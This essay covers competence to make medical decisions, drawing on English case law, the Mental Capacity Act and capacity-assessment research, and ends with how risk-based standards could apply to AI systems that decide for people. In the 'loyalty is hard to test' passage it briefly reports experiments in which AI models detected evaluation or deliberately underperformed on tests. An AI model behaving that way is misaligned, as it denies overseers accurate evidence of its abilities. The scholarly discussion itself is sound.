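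According to The Independent's law report, *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993), Thorpe divided the decision into three stages. The patient has to take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. Thorpe found that C could do all three and barred the hospital from amputating, then or in future, without C's written consent.

Each account can explain why Thorpe discounted the psychiatrist's evidence. On the threshold account, the psychiatrist was wrong about the danger and so required too much capacity. On the standing-capacity account, the danger should not have affected her assessment. Thorpe applied Donaldson's guidance, so he did not reject the idea that the capacity required varies with the danger. Yet he found that C, whose capacity was reduced, could refuse an operation that might one day save his life. It probably helped C that he was no longer about to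 die.

*Re T* and *Re C* are good evidence of how a rule works in difficult cases and who is harmed when it fails. But they can't settle which account is right, because judges must often follow earlier rulings, even poorly reasoned ones. Court cases are also an unusual sample, because hospitals go to court only if they have strong grounds to doubt a patient's competence. It is therefore not surprising that, according to *The Right to Choose*, English courts had found the patient unable to decide in every comparable case from 1989 until *Re C*.

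### The Mental Capacity Act

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 now governs most decisions about health and welfare in England and Wales for people aged 16 and over. It presumes that a person has capacity, and it requires others to take all practicable steps to help her decide before they treat her as unable to. She lacks capacity only if both of these are true:

- She can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Failing at any one of these is enough.
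- The reason is an impairment of her mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions.

The list resembles Appelbaum and Grisso's, but it adds memory and has no separate heading for appreciation. It also drops Thorpe's requirement that the patient believe the information, so an assessor worried about disbelief has to treat it as a failure to understand or weigh the information.

The Act also says that people do not lack capacity merely because they make an unwise decision. In court, whoever claims that a person lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not. Lord Donaldson had wanted doubts about a refusal resolved in favour of preserving life, whereas the Act gives the patient the benefit of the doubt. A woman may therefore refuse treatment, even if she will die without it, when the judge thinks there is a 45 percent chance that she lacks capacity. The hospital's application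 failed under this rule in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (2015), the case of the Englishwoman who refused dialysis. After hearing from three psychiatrists and her daughter, the judge decided that, on balance, the woman had capacity.

### Does the Act contain a sliding scale?

The Act does not specify whether a more dangerous decision requires more capacity. Shipsides and colleagues looked for an answer in the Act's history and in later judgments. They distinguish three things that might increase with risk: the ability a person needs, the proof a court needs, and the effort assessors put in.

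Legal authorities disagree about whether more serious decisions require greater ability. Donaldson's sentence supports the view that they do, and Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss repeated the idea in *Re MB* (1997), which concerned a woman who wanted a caesarean but was terrified of needles. The Act's code of practice adds that understanding matters even more when the consequences could be grave, and a Supreme Court judge referred to that passage in 2021. In 1993, however, the Law Commission came to doubt that "greater capacity" existed, as opposed to the ability to understand more information, or more significant information. Its draft bill required only that a person could follow an explanation in broad terms and simple language. The judge in the dialysis case said that the outcome of a decision was irrelevant to capacity.

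The Law Commission had assumed that civil courts already required stronger proof when the consequences were graver. The House of Lords rejected that idea in 2008, in a case about taking a child from its parents. Lady Hale said that the seriousness of the consequences made no difference to the standard of proof, and Lord Hoffmann said that there was only one civil standard. Because the Act uses that standard, an English court can't follow DeMarco's proposal to demand clearer proof of competence when a choice is riskier.

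Shipsides and colleagues conclude that the Act sets one standard of capacity and, in court, one standard of proof. But they find that risk still matters indirectly, because the relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. They imagine two men recovering from head injuries who want to make the same kind of risky investment, one with a tiny part of his savings and the other with nearly all of them. The second man has to understand what his future care will cost and how he would pay for it if he lost the money. He may therefore lack capacity when the first man has it, even if their abilities are identical. The approach also avoids asymmetry between accepting and refusing treatment, since a patient has to understand the same consequences in either case.

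The authors admit that this works only when danger makes a decision more complicated. Lawlor's choice between cake and death is as simple as a choice between cake and biscuits, so the Act would require little more of a prisoner who chose death. A supporter of the threshold account will think the standard should be higher in such a case.

Risk also affects how thoroughly assessors must check a person's capacity. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to life after doctors accepted a man's repeated refusals of life-saving treatment. He had shown symptoms of a mental disorder, and nobody had checked his capacity.

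Outside court, the Act protects a carer or doctor who takes reasonable steps to check a person's capacity, reasonably believes that she lacks it, and acts in her best interests. Shipsides and colleagues think that in an emergency doctors need little to justify that belief if treatment would save her life, and that they need firmer grounds for accepting a dangerous refusal. Few decisions reach a judge, so for most patients the danger of a choice can affect who makes it, even though there is a single legal standard.

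This also weakens the authors' reply to the legal scholar Elyn Saks, who objected in 1991 that a sliding scale requires someone to define harm. They answer that the Act's standard doesn't mention harm and requires only that the person be able to understand and weigh the consequences. That is true of the standard, but a doctor deciding how thoroughly to investigate, or whether to act at once, still has to judge how bad the outcome would be.

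### Children who may consent but not refuse

English courts separate ability from authority more openly for people under 18. Government guidance in 1980 allowed doctors, in exceptional cases, to prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Mrs Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. She won in the Court of Appeal but lost in the House of Lords, then the highest court, in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985). Lord Fraser thought it close to absurd that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set, and he held that a girl under 16 can consent to contraceptive treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to know what it involves.

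The Gillick ruling replaced a status test with a functional one. Cave notes in *Goodbye Gillick?* (2014) that the judges asked whether a child could understand, not whether she had understood. A doctor could therefore find her competent before she had decided anything. Culver and Gert would assess an adult in the same way.

Lord Donaldson said in two cases that competence does not give a child an adult's authority to refuse treatment. One of them, *Re R* (1991), concerned a 15-year-old girl who refused medication and who could make rational decisions at some times but not at others. Donaldson said that treatment requires only one valid consent, so doctors may treat even a competent child who refuses if a parent or the court consents.

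The girl in *Re W*, called J in the Independent's report *Court can order medical treatment for minor* (1992), was a 16-year-old orphan with anorexia who refused to move to a specialist hospital. Mr Justice Thorpe, who decided C's case the following year, found that she could make an informed decision but authorised the treatment anyway. During her appeal, her condition worsened until she risked irreversible damage to her brain and reproductive organs, and the Court of Appeal ordered the move. Donaldson remarked that anorexia can destroy the ability to make an informed choice, but the ruling did not depend on finding that it had done so in her case. Lord Justice Balcombe said that the court should strongly favour a child's wishes until following them would probably lead to death or severe permanent injury. According to Cave, he also accepted that there is logically no difference between the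 ability to consent and the ability to refuse.

Judges have also overruled children by finding them incompetent. They did this in *Re L* and *Re E*, where children had refused life-sustaining treatment, and Cave reports the criticism that they had raised the standard beyond what any child could meet. English courts have thus used both Culver and Gert's method and Buchanan and Brock's. Thorpe's method is more honest with the child, who learns that she was overruled because of the danger. It also shows that judges can overrule a competent person without first redefining competence, though only for an age group over which they already had protective powers.

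In *E & F* (2021), as summarised by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, two young Jehovah's Witnesses refused blood transfusions. F was 17 and a half and had torn his spleen in a motorcycle accident. The Court of Appeal agreed that he was competent, but upheld the rule that his welfare came first, with no presumption in favour of his decision. Six months later, he could have refused a transfusion as an adult. Neither patient turned out to need one.

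In the same year, Sir James Munby rejected a challenge to the rule by X, a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness. According to *When is a refusal by a 16 or 17 year old of treatment determinative?* on the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, he said that the court's aim was to secure the child's future autonomy as an adult, and that any change to the rule was a matter for Parliament. That aim justifies keeping a child alive until she can reconsider. But a 19-year-old might reconsider too, and doctors must respect her refusal if she has capacity. So a patient's age determines whether her refusal is binding, however carefully doctors have tested her understanding.

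### The challenge from disability rights

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges the functional test. It gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and exercise them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation, whereas the 2005 Act tests mental ability. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the Convention concluded that a state may not deny people legal capacity because they lack mental ability, and it rejected functional tests along with status and outcome tests. The committee wants people to get support in making their own decisions. If nobody can discover what a person wants, it says others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her best interests.

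The committee's charge that the Act discriminates is serious. Suppose two men are equally unable to weigh up a treatment, one because of a brain injury and the other because he is dominated by a faith healer. Only the first can lack capacity under the Act, because only he has an impairment of the mind or brain.

Defenders of capacity tests reply that someone must still decide for a patient who is unconscious, or who says yes and no within the same minute. The committee's own approach requires others to judge when they can no longer find out what a person wants, which is partly a judgment about what she can do. Defenders can add that the Act already requires support before anyone finds a person incapable. Shipsides and colleagues set the dispute aside because they expect capacity laws to survive in many countries for the foreseeable future, which may be right but doesn't answer the committee.

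This reply is strongest when a patient's wishes are unclear. It is weaker for a woman with dementia who says plainly and repeatedly that she wants to go home, but can't understand that she will probably fall there and lie undiscovered. The committee would have others explain the danger, arrange what help they can, and respect her wish. Under the Act, if she can't understand the danger even with help, someone else decides where she lives, and her wish is only one thing they must consider.

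## What studies of capacity assessment show

A functional test needs evidence of what a person can do. Most assessors get it by talking to the patient and relying on their own experience, so it is hard to tell whether two assessors are applying the same standard. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to measure the four abilities directly. The resulting scores compare a patient's understanding of a treatment with other people's, but they don't establish how well she needs to understand it.

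### The MacArthur studies

In *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) tested 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with angina, a form of heart disease. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age, education and occupation.

To test understanding, interviewers read out five paragraphs about an illness and its treatments, then asked people to explain them in their own words. To test reasoning, they described someone choosing among three treatments, asked which one people would recommend, and scored the explanations on skills such as comparing the options and thinking about consequences. They tested appreciation only in the patients, since the healthy people had no illness to acknowledge. A patient scored low if he denied symptoms that his doctors had documented, or insisted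 that treatment couldn't help even after the interviewer asked him to imagine that his reason for thinking so was false.

The table gives the percentage of each group whose scores were "impaired".

| Group | Understanding | Reasoning | Appreciation | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28 | 24 | 23 | 52 |
| Depression | 5 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Angina | 7 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Healthy | 2 | 2 | Not tested | 4 |

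The angina row contains a small error, because its three separate figures add up to less than 12. "Impaired" means only that a score was unusually low. Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5 percent of any healthy group would fall below them, and they warned against treating a low score as a finding of incompetence.

Even so, these results are strong evidence against judging competence by diagnosis, since nearly half of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on every measure. The share of patients whose competence is in doubt also depends heavily on which abilities a court requires. If it requires only understanding, the share is 28 percent of the schizophrenia group. If it requires all three abilities, the share of the same patients rises to 52 percent.

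Among patients who saw no value in treatment, those with schizophrenia mostly believed that it was intended to harm them, while those with depression mostly thought they were too sick for anything to help. Culver and Gert's patient who was terrified of ECT would probably have passed this part of the test, since he accepted that the treatment would probably cure him.

Understanding also depended on how interviewers explained the information. When they went through it again, one paragraph at a time, the average score rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10 in the schizophrenia group and from 6.1 to 8.4 in the matched healthy group. An assessor who stops after one long explanation will underestimate many people's understanding, though some of the most disturbed patients gained little from the repetition.

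The study probably understates how common impairment is, because doctors kept some of their most disturbed patients out of it. Grisso and Appelbaum compared their results with an earlier finding that only about 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refuse treatment. The comparison implies that most impaired patients with schizophrenia agree to treatment, so doctors rarely check their competence. Grisso and Appelbaum suggested giving such patients more teaching or an independent clinical review, because sending them all to court would be expensive and delay treatment.

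### An interview without a pass mark

The research tests were too long for everyday use, and they used standard cases rather than the patient's own. Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi therefore developed a shorter interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) reports a trial of the interview with 40 patients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder and 40 matched healthy people. The patients did worse on average at understanding and reasoning, but many did as well as the healthy people.

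The interviewer tells the patient about her illness, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, with the risks and benefits of each. He then asks questions about each ability and scores each answer 2 if it is adequate, 1 if partial and 0 if inadequate. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, a study that used the interview, gives the maximum scores as 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice.

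The manual doesn't add these scores together. A high total could hide a failure that matters. A patient could believe that her doctors are impostors and that nothing they say applies to her, yet still score 16 points out of 20 by getting full marks for everything except appreciation.

The manual doesn't set a pass mark either. In their 1995 paper, Grisso and Appelbaum explained that no single score could be used to decide competence in every case, because the ability a patient needs may vary with the illness, the treatment and the probable consequences. That is close to the threshold account. But someone who prefers a fixed standard can use the same interview and choose a pass mark, as some researchers have, so the scores alone don't support one account over the other.

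Different raters give very similar scores. According to *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*, a university summary sheet, three raters in the 1997 study scored 20 patients and 20 healthy people. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.99 for understanding and 0.87 for appreciation, the lowest of the four abilities. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013) found agreement of at least 0.93 on every question when raters scored 39 psychiatric inpatients.

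This agreement is about scores, though, and two doctors who both give a patient 4 out of 6 for understanding may still disagree about whether that makes the patient competent to refuse an amputation. In some studies, the raters also heard the same answers. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, a study of patients in a secure hospital, psychiatrists interviewed patients jointly to check their agreement. Their agreement shows that they scored the same answers alike, but a patient might have answered differently the next morning.

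### What a good score can miss

Tan and colleagues (2006) used the MacCAT-T to assess ten young women with anorexia nervosa. *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins 2023) reports that all ten counted as competent on the test. Two clearly lacked appreciation, so the test seems to have missed a failure that it should detect. The others knew they were ill but would not gain weight, and one said that she would rather die. The study shows that a person can score well while an illness dominates what she wants, though ten patients are too few to show how common this is.

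Tan and colleagues suggested that assessors might discount "pathological values", those that come from the disorder. This suggestion is also subject to Den Hartogh's warning about doctors who start judging what a patient's values ought to be.

Hawkins uses two invented patients based on real ones. Terence has had anorexia for two years and still has a good chance of full recovery. He knows he may starve, but he refuses feeding because he would rather die than gain weight. Donna is an artist with diabetes who adjusted well to losing one leg and calmly agreed to lose the other. Just after the second operation, her husband tells her he is leaving, and she refuses the antibiotics that would protect her from infection. Both patients die. Both pass the usual test of capacity because they understand their situations and their choices fit what they want at the time.

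Hawkins thinks the test misses what matters, which is whether a person can look after her own interests at least as well as most people can. She would keep the four abilities as a minimum. A patient who has them all would still be incompetent to make a particular decision if both of these were true:

- There is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own interests.
- She has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely than usual.

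Trained assessors would decide whether a choice is a serious mistake by considering how happy the patient is likely to be, how much she will suffer, and whether she can pursue what matters to her, judging each as she would come to see it. If they can't agree, her decision stands. Someone who has had anorexia for many years, with little hope of recovery and a poor quality of life, might therefore be competent to refuse feeding when Terence is not.

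Both conditions are needed, because the first alone would let doctors overrule anyone who chose badly, and the second alone would let them overrule people because of a diagnosis. But the proposal again faces the problem Wicclair raised. If Terence agreed to be fed, he would not be making a mistake, so he would count as competent even though his illness and reasoning were the same.

The evidence would also be hard to interpret. Hawkins suggests studying the quality of life of patients who recover from anorexia. If they are glad to be alive, that is a good reason to think Terence is making a mistake. But they judge their lives by the values they have after recovering, and someone has to explain why those values should count for more than the ones he has now.

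Assessors can also be wrong about how a choice will turn out. One psychiatrist in *Difficult Capacity Cases* described a man with a paranoid personality disorder and an old leg injury who demanded an amputation, which his surgeon preferred to avoid. The psychiatrist thought the man had come to care more about winning the argument than about a good outcome, but considered this typical of him and found him competent. The man had the operation and did very well, partly because he was determined to prove himself right. A panel applying Hawkins's rule might have stopped him.

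Other psychiatrists in the same study worried about patients who talk well but can't act on what they say, such as some people with brain damage from alcohol. A man may explain exactly how he will take his medicine and cook for himself, then do neither. The psychiatrists looked for evidence of how such patients managed at home and asked the patients about it. A short interview can miss this kind of failure just as easily, even though the failure has little to do with values.

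### Whether assessors raise the bar

Measuring a patient's abilities doesn't show how doctors use the results to judge her competence. Berens and Kim say clinicians widely accept and use a standard that rises with risk, citing a 2006 video experiment by Kim and colleagues. Video suits this question because researchers can show clinicians the same patient giving the same answers and change only the risk.

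Interviews with doctors support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. The psychiatrists in *Difficult Capacity Cases* who described raising the threshold were talking about their hardest cases, so the interviews don't show how often doctors raise it in ordinary cases. Half of the 26 psychiatrists in the study worked in England, so some may have been following Lord Donaldson's advice in *Re T*.

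*Going home?* reports observations of staff assessing people with dementia who were about to leave hospital, and compares these with what staff said in interviews. The staff's fears about what would happen to a patient affected their judgments of her capacity. They were likely to find that she lacked capacity if she disagreed with the team, and tended not to assess her if she agreed. One psychiatric nurse thought that the team decided what it wanted for the patient and then worked out how to get there, and suggested assessing everyone routinely.

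This differs from Buchanan and Brock's recommendation, under which a patient who wants to go home against advice needs more ability but can still show that she has it. If staff find her incompetent because she disagrees, they are using the outcome test that the Law Commission rejected. The observations can't fully show which standard staff are applying, since a patient who doesn't grasp how likely she is to fall is also more likely to disagree with the team. But they support the fear that assessors who are allowed to consider danger will stop looking closely at ability.

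Ability may matter less to the public than it does in either account. *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity* (Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which Americans read about a person with serious cognitive decline who either wanted a treatment or didn't. Most thought others should follow the person's wishes, even though the person would fail most tests of competence. Respondents were more likely to say this if they thought the person was still his or her "true self". That is only a correlation, and some respondents may have decided to respect the wish first and then described it as authentic.

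### What current practice can prove

Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications. Their search of three databases returned 1,058 articles, from which two readers independently selected those that argued for or against a rising standard, leaving 28. The reviewers added the other 13 publications, including five books, from reference lists and their own knowledge.

For riskier decisions, 22 supported a higher threshold, 12 wanted only stronger evidence of competence, as DeMarco and Pugh do, and seven supported neither. So a large majority gave risk some role, including most opponents of a higher threshold.

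These numbers are a poor guide to how many experts hold each view. Drane, Buchanan, Brock and Wilks together wrote seven of the 22 supporting publications, and Wicclair wrote three of the 12 that wanted only stronger evidence. Berens and Kim also acknowledge that the classification required judgment. They put Lawlor among those who want only stronger evidence, although he would require more ability from a prisoner choosing death than from one choosing cake.

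The most common argument for a rising threshold, found in 17 publications, was that it fits medical practice, the law or ordinary ideas of competence. Fourteen publications said it balances autonomy and welfare, but most did not explain the balancing in detail. On the other side, 11 publications objected to the asymmetry between accepting and refusing treatment, and 11 objected to paternalism.

Much of the disagreement came from different definitions of competence. Of the 17 publications that defined it as depending partly on things outside the person, such as risk, 16 supported a rising threshold, compared with none of the nine that defined it by the person's abilities alone. Writers who define competence differently can therefore accept all the same evidence about assessors and still disagree about the threshold.

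A finding that assessors vary the standard for competence from case to case does not show that they should, so it is not enough to support the threshold account, although appeals to practice are popular. For example, a careful study of the doctors who once judged patients' competence by their diagnosis would have shown only how common that mistake was.

Studies could still test Buchanan and Brock's prediction that doctors would abuse an open power to overrule competent patients. Researchers could give two groups of doctors the same cases and let only one group record a patient as "competent but overruled". If that group overruled more patients, particularly those with unusual values, the prediction would look justified.

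## What each account implies for AI systems that decide for people

An AI system usually decides about somebody else's affairs, whereas a patient who refuses an amputation decides about her own leg and lives with the result. A company may let an AI system pay its invoices, a traveller may let it rebook her flights, and a hospital may let it adjust patients' drugs. Buchanan and Brock weigh self-determination against well-being, and in their cases both belong to the patient. When an AI system decides, one person may have handed over the decision while others bear the harm.

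Few writers have applied either account of competence directly to AI, so most of the implications have to be inferred. Surrogates are the best starting point because they also decide for someone else.

### Competence to decide for another

*Competency to Decide for Another* (Saks, 2020) asks how much ability a surrogate needs. Saks found a large literature on deciding for oneself but nothing on this question. It comes up, for example, when a woman holds power of attorney for a husband with severe dementia and then her own abilities start to decline.

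Saks would disqualify a patient only for patently false beliefs, such as the belief that her own thoughts can kill. In Saks's view, people are free, within limits, to decide what is true as well as what is good. She asks more of a surrogate, who should have no significant false beliefs, as far as anyone can tell. Suppose an antipsychotic drug carries a 30 percent risk of tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. A surrogate who thinks the risk is 28 percent is close enough, but one who thinks it is 1 percent is arguably not competent to decide about the drug.

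Her reason is that a surrogate loses much less than a patient does by being overruled. Overruling patients about their own bodies is an affront to them, and they usually know and care about their own interests more than anyone else does. A surrogate may enjoy being the one who chooses, but it makes little sense to sacrifice some of the patient's well-being for that. Patients therefore have a right to be unreasonable that surrogates lack.

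An AI system is an extreme case of such a surrogate. Nobody has shown that a payment system has any interest in making its own decisions, so there is no such interest to weigh against the harm of its mistakes. Only the principal's self-determination counts, and it can favour either delegating or not delegating. She loses control of the decisions she hands over, but she also exercises self-determination by choosing who handles her affairs.

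Saks considers a patient who chooses her husband as her surrogate to show her love, though she knows her sister would decide better. Respecting that choice may matter more than getting the best decision. By the same reasoning, a competent adult may let an unreliable app choose her meals or her shares, just as she may choose them badly herself. Others can warn her, but her own competence entitles her to take the risk. The app's competence becomes a concern for others when the person relying on it is responsible for someone else. A hospital that lets a system adjust its patients' drugs is in the surrogate's position and has to choose the system reasonably.

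Unlike a patient deciding for himself, a surrogate must also find out what the patient used to say about treatment, work out what he valued, and care enough to do both. Nobody tests whether a patient is loyal to himself, but a delegate must be loyal as well as competent. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites an economic result that delegation is efficient only when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

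Loyalty is hard to test. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, mention experiments in which leading AI models detected that researchers were evaluating them, or deliberately did worse on tests. Psychiatrists have a similar problem with patients who explain perfectly how they will manage at home but then don't. Psychiatrists can check by asking the neighbours, and whoever tests an AI system similarly needs records of what it did when it was working, as well as its test scores.

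### The competence of the person using the system

Computer scientists and ethicists have already considered decision-making capacity in technology design, but they applied it to the user. *The Heart of the Matter*, by Burton, Clayville and colleagues, describes Joe, an invented heart patient with early dementia and an implanted defibrillator that can restart his heart. His doctor tells him that this would be very painful and would probably have to happen repeatedly. Joe asks to have the device turned off at his next visit, but changes his mind at home, and nobody is sure how much he understood.

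If Joe has capacity, a specialist will carry out his decision, but people who use technology mostly carry out their own decisions, often instantly. Burton and colleagues therefore propose "decisional-executive capacity", which a user has if he is in a fit state both to make a decision and to carry it out in a way he will be happy with later. A drunk man writing to his former girlfriend may lack it. He could plan for this while sober by setting a 15-minute delay on his emails, or by telling his self-driving car not to circle her block.

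A person's competence matters when they delegate a decision, because delegating is itself a decision. If Joe instructed his defibrillator to decide on its own whether to restart his heart, his doctors would have to ask whether he was competent to give that instruction, however good the device's decisions were.

Burton and colleagues also suggest that software could assess whether a user has capacity. They think it would be less prone than doctors to find patients competent when those patients agree with the advice. That is possible, but they report no test of it, and software trained on doctors' past findings could pick up the same bias. Such a system would also have more power than one that only chose treatments, since it would decide which patients may choose for themselves.

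### Ability and permission

A patient with enough ability can normally make her own decision without anyone's permission, but an AI system's ability doesn't entitle it to decide for people without permission. A surgeon may know better than his patient which operation would suit her, but this doesn't give him the right to choose it. The President's Commission thought the same was true of a computer.

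Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, distinguish autonomy as a capability, meaning the knowledge and experience to decide well with little oversight, from autonomy as a right, meaning the authority to commit resources and act. A system can have the capability without the right. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) points out that a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make.

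Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, turn this separation into advice for developers. They define autonomy as how far a developer designs a system to operate without its user, and treat it as a choice that the system's capability doesn't settle. To show this, they imagine a user asking a system, whose model and tools stay the same throughout, to help her understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

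| Level | The user's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the system suggests searches or writes summaries when she wants them |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The system plans and does the work, but asks for her views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The system asks her only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
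| 5 | Observer | The system does everything, and she can only watch or switch it off |

They recommend the first level for expert work where mistakes are costly, and the fourth for tasks that involve many small decisions.

The line between advising and deciding is less firm than the table suggests. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on the economists' distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that selects the options and describes the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while a manager still signs every form. Kerr and Gruben, in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers*, give the example of drivers who follow a navigation system even when they are fairly sure it is wrong. If a manager approves everything a system proposes, her company should judge the system as if it were making the decisions.

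A machine's good performance can still give someone other than the machine a claim. Kerr and Gruben report Kerr's earlier argument, made with two colleagues, that malpractice law will come to require machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than a doctor's. A patient could then complain that her doctor hadn't used it.

Kerr and Gruben would prefer AI to support doctors rather than replace them, partly because they think doctors should have some "dignity of risk", the freedom to act on their own judgment and sometimes be wrong. The phrase comes from the disability movement, where it refers to people taking risks with their own lives, so it is much less convincing when applied to doctors, who take risks with their patients' lives. Their better argument is that medicine has advanced because doctors tried things, and that doctors who stop making diagnoses will lose the skill.

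### No presumption of competence

Den Hartogh's practical and moral reasons for presuming that adults are competent don't apply to AI. Before anyone relies on a system, its developer can test it on thousands of cases, including the 3,000 prescription checks that would be absurd to ask of a patient. And requiring software to pass a test before it makes a decision doesn't insult it.

A presumption might still apply once a system is at work. Saks would choose the best available surrogate but replace her only if she fell below a minimum standard. That respects the patient's choice and the surrogate's interest in keeping the role. Software has no such interest, so its principal can replace it as soon as something better appears, unless people have come to depend on the way it works.

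*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting an AI system's authority as evidence about the system comes in. Nobody should treat a patient this way, because her authority over her own body would rise and fall with her last few decisions, and she would never know whether her next one would be honored.

### Setting the bar decision by decision

Adapting the formula for patients and surrogates shows how the threshold account would set the bar for an AI system. The adaptation is an inference from Buchanan and Brock, and the numbers are invented. Hand over the decision when

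(AI's error rate − human's error rate) × harm ≤ net value to the person of handing over

The net value is the time and effort she saves, minus what she loses by not deciding for herself. It is negative if she would rather decide. The harm is how much worse the wrong option is than the right one, which can be small even when the subject is serious. In Saks's example, a dying patient has to choose among several medicines that would all make him equally comfortable, so it hardly matters who chooses.

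Suppose an AI system would get a decision wrong 10 percent of the time and a person would get it wrong 2 percent of the time. She finds the work dull, so handing the decision to the system has a value of 1 to her. In a second case, the error rates are reversed, but she likes making the decision, so handing it over has a value of −1.

| | Harm of 5 | Harm of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI errs more (10 percent against 2), and the net value is 1 | 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, which is less than 1, so hand over | 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, which is more than 1, so keep the decision |
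| The AI errs less (2 percent against 10), and the net value is −1 | −0.08 × 5 = −0.4, which is more than −1, so keep the decision | −0.08 × 20 = −1.6, which is less than −1, so hand over |

In both cases the answer changes when the harm passes 12.5, but in opposite directions. As the stakes rise, the threshold account calls for a better decision-maker, which means more human control only if the human makes fewer mistakes than the system. A keen amateur investor might sensibly pick shares with her pocket money and let a more accurate system manage her pension.

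As with patients, the second row changes if deciding for herself matters more to her as the stakes rise, which is more likely with cancer treatment than with a pension. At a net value of −4, for example, she should keep the decision even when the harm is 20.

She may also be able to hand over the decision and have someone review it. Suppose a reviewer catches three-quarters of the weaker system's mistakes, cutting its error rate from 10 percent to 2.5, and paying the reviewer cuts the net value from 1 to 0.5. When the harm is 20, the reviewed system adds only 0.005 × 20 = 0.1 in harm, so handing over is now worthwhile. When the harm is 5, she gains 0.6 without a reviewer and about 0.48 with one, so the reviewer is worth paying for only when the stakes are high.

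Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend something similar for AI systems that delegate to people and to one another. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, a system could hold a standing permission, based on a safety certificate or a good record. In fields such as healthcare, it would get permission for one task at a time. That permission would expire when the task ended and might need a human's approval. They also distinguish a system's reputation, its public record, from the level of trust a particular delegator requires for a particular task. When the stakes are high, even a system with an excellent reputation can fall short of that level.

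Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, put a rising bar into mathematical form. An action must satisfy four conditions. It has to be what the user meant, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted method, and fall within the system's authority. The system may act alone only if

probability that the action meets all four conditions ≥ α(severity of the action)

where α is a threshold that never falls as severity increases. A system that is 95 percent sure might therefore move a meeting but not delete a customer's records. This looks like Buchanan and Brock's account, but the two differ in what has to increase. Buchanan and Brock require more ability from the person who decides, whereas Armesto and Kolb require more confidence that a particular action is permitted. In that respect they are closer to DeMarco.

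The main objections to a variable bar for patients have little force when the bar is applied to AI systems. A company that won't let its payment system approve large invoices isn't being paternalistic towards the system, and it isn't odd to let a system grant refunds but not refuse them. The objections apply again if a government forbids a competent adult to use AI for her own risky decisions, because the government is then overruling her for her own good.

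A doctor judges how dangerous a patient's choice is, but an AI system may make thousands of choices a day. If a person has to rate the danger of each one, delegation saves little work. If the system rates them itself, it is like a patient who sets the standard for her own competence. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem for their fourth level, since a system told to seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably recognise them.

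### Certifying ability for a kind of decision

One solution is to decide in advance what a system may do, which is closer to the standing-capacity account. In Culver and Gert's version of that account, an assessor would determine whether a system can make a certain kind of decision, and the finding would hold whatever the stakes.

Armesto and Kolb illustrate this with a travel system that may rebook a domestic flight on its own if the cabin is the same and the new fare is only a little higher. It must ask first when the trip is international, when there might be a visa problem, or when the new fare exceeds a cap. Rebooking an international trip is a different kind of decision because it raises visa questions that a domestic one doesn't. A fare just above the cap raises no new question, so the cap, like a spending limit on invoices, is a separate precaution.

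Culver and Gert count two decisions as the same kind if anyone who understands one understands the other. This relies on how human abilities go together, which may not hold for software. A system that reads leases faultlessly might misread an employment contract that a lawyer would find no harder, so an assessor has to test each kind of decision that he might take for granted in a person. A long record can't replace those tests if it covers the wrong cases. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a system could build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

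*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that people must not mistake performance for competence. It recommends asking whether a clinical system can uphold the four usual principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. A system could always recommend the drug most likely to prolong life and still fail a patient who would prefer a shorter life at home.

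Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that an outside body would issue after testing a system. The developer would have to renew it whenever the system got new tools or moved to a new setting, so any standing the system had would last only until the next significant change. The certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which the system operates, but not how well it decides. For example, a hospital could use it to check that a system asks before changing a dose, but would need other evidence that the dose is right.

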